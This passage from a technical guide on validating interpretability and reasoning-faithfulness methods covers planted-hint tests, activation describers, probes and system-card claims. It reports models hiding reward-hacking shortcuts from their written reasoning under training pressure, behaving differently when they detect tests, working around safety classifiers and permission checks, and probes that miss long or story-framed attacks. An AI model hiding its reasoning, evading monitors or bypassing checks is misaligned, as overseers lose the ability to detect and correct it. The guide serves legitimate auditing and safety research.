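| Qwen3 1.7B | 68 points | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 points | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65 points | 6.4% |

The questions without a hint are essential for measuring how often a model would choose the hinted option anyway. The three larger models chose it about 22% of the time without the hint and between 85 and 90% of the time with it. So roughly a quarter of the answers that matched the hint would probably have matched without it, and an explanation that omits the hint in those cases may be accurate.

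An explanation can also mention the hint without saying that it influenced the answer. Qwen3 8B's explanations mentioned the hint 16.7% of the time when the model had not followed it, but only 3.1% of the time when it had, so the overall rate of 6.4% overstates how often the explanations disclosed a hint that the model had followed. Step 5 checks for the opposite error, which is crediting hints that made no difference. A model that credited every hint would make this error and still get a perfect score in step 4.

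These justifications were cut off after 48 tokens, and the Qwen models had their long reasoning switched off. The figures therefore don't measure how often a much larger model leaves a hint out of several pages of reasoning. A high score would also apply only to the kind of hint that the user planted. For example, a model might report an expert's opinion but never mention that it favoured the first option in the list.

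### Cutting the reasoning short or corrupting it

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be tested more directly. The user cuts the reasoning off partway through and makes the model answer at once, or changes one step and lets the model continue from there. If the answer doesn't change, it probably didn't depend on the missing or altered text. Lanham and colleagues tried this in 2023 and found that the answer often stayed the same.

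Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 like this:

17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408

The user changes 340 to 350 in the model's written reasoning. If the model is using the written steps, it should now answer 418. Checking for that exact wrong answer is a much stricter test than checking for any change, because corrupted text can also cause random mistakes. The user should also rerun the original reasoning several times to see how often the answer varies anyway.

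An answer of 408 is harder to interpret because the model may have ignored its written steps, or it may have noticed the mistake and silently corrected it. A capable model can therefore fail this test because it checks its work. An answer of 418 shows that the text influenced the result, but not that the text is complete, since a hint the text doesn't mention could have determined which calculation the model wrote down.

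### When training penalises the reasoning

Results from either test can go out of date when training continues. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the reasoning's use of shortcut-related terms fell by 61% over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

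Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. The model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure on the text made it stop mentioning them in the other run. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement in that other run, even though the behaviour got worse.

The reasoning was still worth reading at the end of the run, since it mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over. But a user who wants to rely on written reasoning should find out whether training ever rewarded or penalised its content, and repeat the planted-hint test after any further training.

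### Does the explanation draw on the hint?

An explanation can omit the hint and still depend on it. Eftekharizadeh looked for this dependence in the models' activations while the models explained their answers. The study tried three common kinds of evidence and paired each with a control meant to measure how much of the result was unrelated to which option the hint named.

**Finding the important components.** The components with the largest effects on the explanation carried 1.85 times as much of the hint's effect as random components of the same kind. The study had required a ratio of at least 2, because a small lead could easily be noise.

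Copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it moved the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint itself. Copying activations from a run with a different hint moved them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whichever hint that run had, so the result is little evidence that the explanation uses information from the decision.

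**Erasing a direction.** A linear method could identify almost perfectly which option the hint had named (R² of 0.94 to 0.97), but erasing the direction it found had hardly any effect. The largest effect, in Llama 3.2 3B, was 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint, and erasing a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of that 0.28%.

Llama 3.2 1B did pass a version of the last test that replaced the direction's value instead of erasing it. However, the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as those along a random one, which could by itself explain the pass. Changing the hint while holding the answer fixed also changes whether the hint matches the answer, so even with edits of equal size, a pass wouldn't have shown that the model was using the identity of the hinted option.

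Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the explanations' use of the hint is "not established". The null result from erasing a direction is weak evidence, because the edit changed only one direction at one token position and the model could still get the hint from the prompt. The controls are the more useful part of the study, because without them any of these results could have been mistaken for evidence of causal use.

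### How a second model learns to describe activations

Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which gave no uplift in the CHIVE tests, learn to describe activations in different ways.

To build an oracle, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the target model on about a million examples. Each prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers take the oracle's own activation h and add the target's activation v, rescaled to the same length:

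h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Some training questions are about the target's instructions, such as what tone it should take. Others are yes-or-no questions about the text, or require the oracle to give the words just before or after the activation. The correct answers all come from the text, so an oracle can learn to reconstruct the text and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate.

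An NLA needs no questions or answers. In the version that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few short passages of English. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the passages back into an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

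‖h − ĥ‖²

so the verbaliser earns a reward whenever its text helps the reconstructor. Nothing in this objective requires readable text. The researchers therefore start the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at that point in a text. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to that style. After this start the reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and after full training 60 to 80%.

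### Does the description need the activation?

The most basic control is to give the same describer the input text without the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran this control in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), on questions such as which currency a country uses. They use "privileged information" to mean anything accessible from the internals but not from the outside.

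LIT, a forerunner of activation oracles, averaged 64% on Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary Llama, given only the input text, also averaged 64%. On a second model, Ministral, LIT scored 61% and the ordinary model scored 68% from the text alone. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and had Llama answer from the reconstruction. Llama averaged 64% again, so LIT could have got its score by recovering the text.

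A describer can also answer from its own knowledge instead of from the activations. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people, then asked LIT, which had never seen the biographies, about the activations for each name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the names gave a clue to nationality. When the researchers shuffled the details between people, it was right 3% of the time.

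They also reversed the test by training the describer on invented people about whom the target had no information. LIT gave the "right" answers 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could account for the bottom of that range, but the higher scores came from information the describer had learned in its own training.

These results are strong evidence against the older methods, but they don't rule out better ones. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled biographies, and their oracles scored about 14% on open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained describer. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle scored 35%. These scores suggest that the oracles get some information from the activations, but nobody knows how much the activations contained. The fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of open questions about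 the invented people correctly, but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions.

NLAs have also beaten a baseline that used only the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3 8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 phrasings, Qwen did better from an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This suggests the activations held something prompting didn't bring out. But the information was also in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. The comparison also wasn't quite equal, because the NLA had extra training and the baseline was only a prompt. Training the same model to write descriptions from the text would be a fairer control.

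### Giving the describer the wrong activation

A second control keeps the question fixed and swaps in an activation from an unrelated text. The description should change. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this with a fixed list of candidate concepts to test whether their ranking changes with the activation. This control is especially useful for oracles, because a question can suggest its own answer. If an oracle's answer is that the model suspects it is being tested, the user should ask the same question about activations from an ordinary chat. The user should also reword the question, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings could shift their oracles' scores by about 10 points.

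A harsher test is to give the oracle a random vector of the same length. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty, so an oracle will often give an answer even when it has little information. Its answers for random vectors show which claims it makes by default, and users should discount those claims when they appear in descriptions of real vectors.

Passing a swap test shows that the description depends on the activation, but it doesn't show that the description is true. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, cite a result by Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better, and Chalnev took the 95.7%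 figure mainly as a sign that the training loop worked.

### Interventions that should change the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran many checks on the NLAs they developed. To test whether the verbaliser and reconstructor were using a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

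They also changed the model in ways that should change the description. Their main case was evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises it is in a test. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to a test. On real coding sessions they flagged 2 of 50, both from conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model itself never mentioned a test. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations raised the rate of flagged responses, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic never raised it, though several of the differences were within noise.

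The method also missed cases. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the model's output mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the NLA's descriptions did. Even descriptions of tokens right next to those remarks didn't mention it. If the descriptions don't mention suspicion, that is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test.

In other experiments, the researchers edited the description and tested whether the model's output changed accordingly. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another case, the prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description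 made odd answers more common, more so than adding a random vector did. That effect was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

In the most convincing case, which involved no steering, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers, and they found such examples.

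### A test that the explanation can't shape

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is the wrong standard. For example, in the description "this state responds to words such as 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news", the first half identifies the activation and the second half says what it does. If the reconstructor can find the activation from the first half, the score is the same whether the second half is true, false or missing.

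Blank and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this, in which an NLA that started from implausible claims ended up explaining 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for a normal one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy, and all the claims were about the input text. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training. When *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the procedure on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

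Šekrst and Geld therefore ask for a check that the verbaliser could not have been trained to pass. In the example above, a user could suppress the state and see whether the model delivers bad news more bluntly. They also want each description to separate claims about the text from claims about the model's thinking, and to mark the latter as hypotheses until they pass such a check. Every report, they propose, should give the error rate for claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the rate for claims about the model's thinking.

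Šekrst and Geld's argument is right about the reconstruction score but, as they acknowledge, less damaging to the developers' case studies, which relied on other evidence. Still, they point out that even the experiments on evaluation awareness do not settle the main claim, because a state that only registers how artificial a prompt looks would respond to the same changes. A user could try to separate the two possibilities by comparing clumsy, artificial prompts from real users with natural-looking prompts that contain clear evidence of a test. If the descriptions mention a test mainly for the clumsy prompts, "the model believes it is being tested" is the wrong reading.

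A describer's error rate on claims about the text is useful only if nobody has trained the describer to lower it. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims about the text and a penalty for false ones, and the claims became substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they now do it only briefly at the end. The describer is now a better tool for reading text, but the judge that scored its claims couldn't check those about the model's thinking, so a user can no longer assume that these have improved at the same rate.

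## Running the checks on a large deployed model

Most of the experiments described so far used models of up to about 8 billion parameters, short prompts and tasks with a measurable answer. A deployed model can be many times larger, which mainly makes the checks take more compute, though a few become infeasible. The bigger problem is that users send prompts nobody tested, so a method can pass every check on the test prompts and then fail in deployment.

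### What the checks cost

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says its recommendations "need not be expensive" even on large models. Nobody has to retrain the model, several nulls take at most one extra pass over the data, bootstraps reuse stored activations, and 20 random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Its experiments used BERT and a small Pythia model, so they don't show that the claim holds for large models, but rough arithmetic supports it for probes.

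Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens, which makes 5 million tokens. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter per token:

2 × 70 billion × 5 million = 7 × 10¹⁷ operations

A current data-centre GPU can process that in about half an hour. Twenty random copies therefore take about ten GPU-hours, or less if the probe reads a middle layer, because the later layers then don't have to run.

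The advice is less practical for methods that themselves need long training. A fair comparison requires training a new SAE for every random copy, and one SAE on Gemma 2 2B took about 12 hours on one GPU. Twenty copies would take about 240 hours for a single layer of a small model, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 30 times as much computation to produce each activation. Most users would stop at one or two copies. That may be enough to show a large gap, but with two copies the p-value can't go below 1/3.

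Stored activations also take up a lot of space when prompts are long. In a model that uses 8,192 numbers per token, at two bytes each, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 16 GB. The user could store only an average for each prompt, but that fixes in advance how the probe combines tokens, which can be a serious mistake.

| What the check requires | Checks |
|---|---|
| Sending text to the model | Planted hints, edited prompts, most tool-free baselines |
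| Stored activations | Shuffled labels, rotations, bootstraps, wrong activations for a describer |
| More runs of the model | Random copies for a probe, ablation, patching, steering, new prompt templates |
| Training the method again | SAEs of other sizes or seeds, SAEs and describers for a random copy |
| Training the model again | Shuffled training labels, remove-and-retrain, planted behaviours |
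| More computation than anyone has | Trying every possible circuit |

The last row is accurate, since a model with only 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰. It makes sense to start at the top of the table and work down, because a claim that fails a check requiring little compute may not be worth testing with one that requires a lot. But the checks that require the least compute also tend to rule out the least. For example, rotating the activations takes almost no compute, but it tests nothing about a linear probe.

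### Checking a model without its weights

Someone who can only send text to a model can still plant hints, edit prompts and measure how often the behaviour changes. They can cut the reasoning short or corrupt it only if the provider shows the full reasoning and lets users alter it. If the provider shows only a summary that doesn't mention the hint, the full reasoning may still have mentioned it.

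An outsider can also check a published claim about a model's internals. If the developer released the transcript, anyone can give it to a language model, ask what was going on in it, and compare the answer with what the developer credits to an interpretability tool. The result is only suggestive if the developer chose or shortened the transcript. The outsider depends on the developer for everything else, but can at least ask for the score on a random copy of the model, the number of seeds, and the number of analyses tried.

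The remaining option is to run the method on an open model of similar design. This tests the method, but the result may not hold for the closed model.

### A probe that missed 99% of long attacks

Some of the best evidence on how deployment affects probes comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). The researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks in the training data were under 10,000 tokens long. In one test, the researchers buried harmful requests in code from public repositories, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

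| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest token score from each of 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

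The plain average fails on long prompts because ordinary tokens dilute the attack. An attack of 500 tokens makes up a quarter of a 2,000-token prompt but less than 0.06% of a 900,000-token one. Learned weights help, but not enough. If each attack token gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack has 98% of the total weight in the short prompt but only about 8% in the long one.

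Taking the highest score avoids dilution but brings back the problem of multiple tests. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 2,000 tokens will do so 0.2% of the time. At 900,000 tokens the figure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 59%

Scoring short windows was a workable compromise, and Kramár and colleagues used it in their further experiments. Adding long prompts to the training data worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive. Neither method handled the other shifts they tested. The window probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

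A single overall score would have hidden most of this. The attention-weighted probe missed seven out of eight long attacks, yet its weighted error across all nine test sets was 3.53%, slightly better than the 3.71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the prompts. The weighting is sensible for a product because it penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, but anyone who wants to know where a probe can be trusted needs a separate score for each test set.

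The study is also a good example of how to handle random seeds. The researchers trained each probe from 100 seeds, used validation data to pick one, and reported its test error. Another seed often did much better on the test data, so using that data to pick the seed would have given a misleadingly low error.

The tool-free baseline is a language model that reads the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than the window probe (2.04% against 2.64%) but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the other 8% to Flash gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide. So a probe can be worth using even if it finds nothing that a reader of the prompt would miss, as long as the case for it rests on lower cost and not on revealing something hidden.

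### Rare behaviour, changing traffic and small stand-ins

There are few natural examples to test on for the behaviours people worry about most. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, or launching other agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, collecting 100 natural examples would require searching at least a million completions. The search would also need a monitor that already works, and it would find only what that monitor can detect.

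Fine-tuning a model to show the behaviour gets around the shortage of examples, but it may leave traces that make the behaviour unusually easy to detect. Inserting a known false report into a real agent transcript, much as the Gemini team inserted attacks into real code, doesn't change the model. However, the model may process an inserted report differently from one it wrote.

The traffic also changes. The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes systems without a fixed distribution of inputs, which, taken strictly, excludes any public chatbot. A tester can fix the distribution by specifying it, for example as "coding sessions from October 2026", but then has to repeat the test when usage changes.

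Small open models are convenient for testing, but results can change with scale. For instance, the check that detected planted dormant pathways did worse on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its normal range. Public datasets can also mislead. Kramár and colleagues found that attention-weighted probes, the design that missed 88% of long attacks, did very well on open datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source.

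Results from tests of written reasoning may transfer between models least well of all. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Planted-hint results from a model that lacks this ability are a poor guide to how a model with it would do on the same test.

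### Interpretability in system cards

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. Anthropic now regularly uses interpretability in its system cards, often for questions that behaviour alone can't settle.

In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". This could mean only that the activations represent the action as a violation, which is a claim about association. It could also mean that the model weighed the violation and went ahead, which needs much more evidence. A useful control would be a set of matched transcripts in which the user explicitly allowed the same action. If the tools detect transgression just as often there, they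 are responding to the kind of action rather than whether it was forbidden.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 gives figures for a similar claim. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for signs that the model recognised a test and that this affected an important decision. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

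By that definition, the 43% is a causal claim, but the scores come from reading activations, not changing them. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. Readers need this estimate most, because awareness that makes the model behave better during tests would make the rest of the assessment too optimistic. The 43% should also be compared with two other scores. The first is the score that the same investigator and judge give without the tools. If they reach 40% from the transcripts alone, the internal evidence adds very little to the score. The second is the score on ordinary conversations, which should be close to zero.

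Anthropic did include an intervention in an earlier card, the one for Claude Opus 4.6. It suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and repeated its behavioural audits, along with tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the result: "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. So the model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. The passage also offers a rival explanation, that wondering about a test is part of how the model recognises misuse and would happen in real use too. thezvi thinks this should be fairly easy to test. The steering reduced the model's spoken awareness of being tested more clearly than its unspoken awareness, so the experiment may understate the effect.

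The questions about labels also apply to the SAE evidence in the cards. The summary *White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the earlier Mythos Preview. Its features had names such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Such a name is a description that needs testing, and a reader would also want to know whether the feature appears when the SAE is trained with another seed or dictionary size.

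*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, written partly by Anthropic staff, acknowledges that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tools' findings with what the transcript alone shows, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools added. It adds that researchers often take the readings after the model has acted, when a representation of past deception may be quite different from an intention to deceive. However, the cards may concentrate on cases where the tools returned unusually specific readings, which could be more reliable than average. The post still recommends treating causal claims from such tools as no more than suggestive. That seems right for the Mythos claims, but the Opus 4.6 experiment supports a somewhat stronger conclusion.

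### Three published checklists

Lan and colleagues list common mistakes in work on model internals, with ways to catch them, and give a ten-step audit for activation patching. Their example is an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main results and find the data, the edited prompts and the baselines sound. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors switch to the difference in logits between "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one. The study's central claim therefore fails, and auditors using a shorter checklist that left out the choice of metric would have missed the problem.

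Their other list has ten items for claims about minimal circuits, including necessity, sufficiency, null baselines and several random seeds. A language model reads a written explanation and marks each item as satisfied or not. A toy explanation of the GPT-2 name circuit satisfied eight of the ten, missing only the items on trying several seeds and looking at ties when pruning. This is a quick way to notice omissions, but the language model has only the write-up, so it can confirm that a paper reports an ablation but not that the ablation was done properly.

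For input attributions, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose ten things to report:

- the model and the exact output being explained
- what counts as a feature
- the baseline input
- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the path or sampling method
- the mathematical properties the method satisfies
- approximation error and seeds
- a randomisation check
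- one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- the known failures that might apply

Their example for a credit model fits in a paragraph and includes a warning that two of the inputs, income and debt-to-income ratio, are correlated. They offer the list as a proposal and leave language models as an open problem. For a chatbot, it isn't clear whether the output to explain is the next token or the whole answer, or whether a feature is a token, a sentence or a retrieved document.

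The workflow in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is the most general of these. Researchers following it report how much error remains with the best explanation they found, and all the explanations that fit equally well rather than just one. They don't have to use the paper's notation, but they have to report nulls, uncertainty and the scope of the claim.

All three sources recommend some kind of randomisation check and a check for variation across runs. Only Lan and colleagues recommend trying the method on a model with a known mechanism. None of the lists includes a comparison with what a user could have found without the method. The activation-reading tools failed that comparison in the CHIVE tests.

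Checklists are usually criticised for creating a false sense of rigour in those who pass them. For example, Sarpong and Commey accept infidelity as a measure of faithfulness, but in the scrambling experiments on tabular models, infidelity scored the scrambled explanation as better about two times in three. A paper could therefore satisfy that checklist item with a score that means very little.

Lan and colleagues anticipate the objection. They want guidelines to be minimal, open to revision, and one consideration among many, and they want people to rely on them only after use has shown them to be trustworthy. They think passing a test makes a study more credible but does not guarantee that it is correct. Where a check is impossible, they want auditors to estimate the resulting uncertainty. The Dead Salmons paper similarly concedes that its framework does not stop researchers from choosing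 the question that favours their preferred explanation, and only requires them to disclose the choice.

These replies are reasonable, but they depend on a careful reader. Someone who sees "8 out of 10" in a summary will probably not ask which two were missing. Recording results instead of ticks on a checklist helps, because readers can then see a weak result.

### A one-page checklist

| Question | What to write down |
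|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Model version, layer, prompts, the exact verb, and a pass mark set in advance |
| What does it assume? | The main assumption and a result that would refute it |
| Could a shortcut explain it? | The score on a control built around the likeliest shortcut |
| Does a random copy do as well? | Both scores, the number of copies and the p-value |
| Is the feature's label right? | Precision and recall, with inactive passages drawn at random |
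| Does the behaviour depend on this part? | The effect of removing it and of removing random parts, with two replacement values |
| Does the result repeat? | The spread over seeds, samples and templates, and the number of analyses tried |
| Does a rival fit as well? | The best rival found, and how the user looked for it |
| Does the method find a planted answer? | How often it does, and how often it "finds" one when nothing is there |
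| What can someone find without it? | The score and cost of the best tool-free baseline |
| Does a written explanation name a planted cause? | The rate when the cause changed the answer, and when it didn't |
| Does it work in use? | A separate score for long prompts, conversations, agent transcripts and recent traffic |
| What did nobody check? | Each missing check and the reason |

Some rows won't apply to a given method. The last one always does.

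### Auditing a deception probe

Suppose a company claims that its probe detects deception in its deployed assistant. The figures in this example are invented. As before, the auditor narrows the claim to answers that contradict the model's default answer. To pass, the probe must still catch at least 80% of these and flag at most 1% of the others.

**A pass.** The test uses short answers from five characters that the probe never saw in training, and each character gives both true and false answers under the same prompt. The probe catches 450 of 500 false answers, or 90%, with between 84 and 95% for each character. It flags 30 of 5,000 true answers, or 0.6%. Its AUROC is 0.97, and the best of 20 random copies reaches 0.66, so p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048. A language model that reads the questions and answers catches 94% at the same false-alarm rate but costs far more. The auditor can write:

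The probe catches 90% of short factual answers that contradict the model's default answer and flags 0.6% of the rest. The probe depends on what the model learned in training. It is cheaper than having a language model read the answers, but it catches slightly fewer contradictions.

**A failure.** The assistant mostly works as an agent, so the auditor takes 200 agent transcripts of about 150,000 tokens and inserts a report of a test that the agent never ran. The probe flags 12 of them, or 6%, and 10 of 1,000 untouched transcripts, or 1%. A low score is therefore almost as common with a false report (94%) as without one (99%):

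The probe misses 94% of inserted false reports in long agent transcripts, so a low score on such a transcript is almost no evidence that its reports are true.

This rules out the company's original wording. The activations may still contain the information, since the probe averages over tokens and could have diluted it. The company could score short windows instead, but it would need new transcripts to test the result, because these would have influenced the design.

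**An inconclusive result.** The company also says that the model uses this direction when it gives false answers. The auditor requires two things: adding the direction must raise the rate of false answers by at least 20 percentage points, and the rise must be larger than nearly all those from directions of equal length fitted to scrambled labels. The rate goes from 30% to 54%, a rise of 24 points, which meets the first requirement. But 3 of 20 scrambled directions raise it by 24 points or more, so p = 4/21 ≈ 0.19:

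Adding the probe's direction makes false answers more common, but so does adding some directions fitted to meaningless labels. The experiment doesn't establish whether the model uses this direction when it answers falsely.

It would be just as wrong to write that the model doesn't use it. With only 100 questions per direction, some of the variation among the scrambled directions is sampling noise, so a run with several hundred questions per direction might separate the real direction from the scrambled ones.
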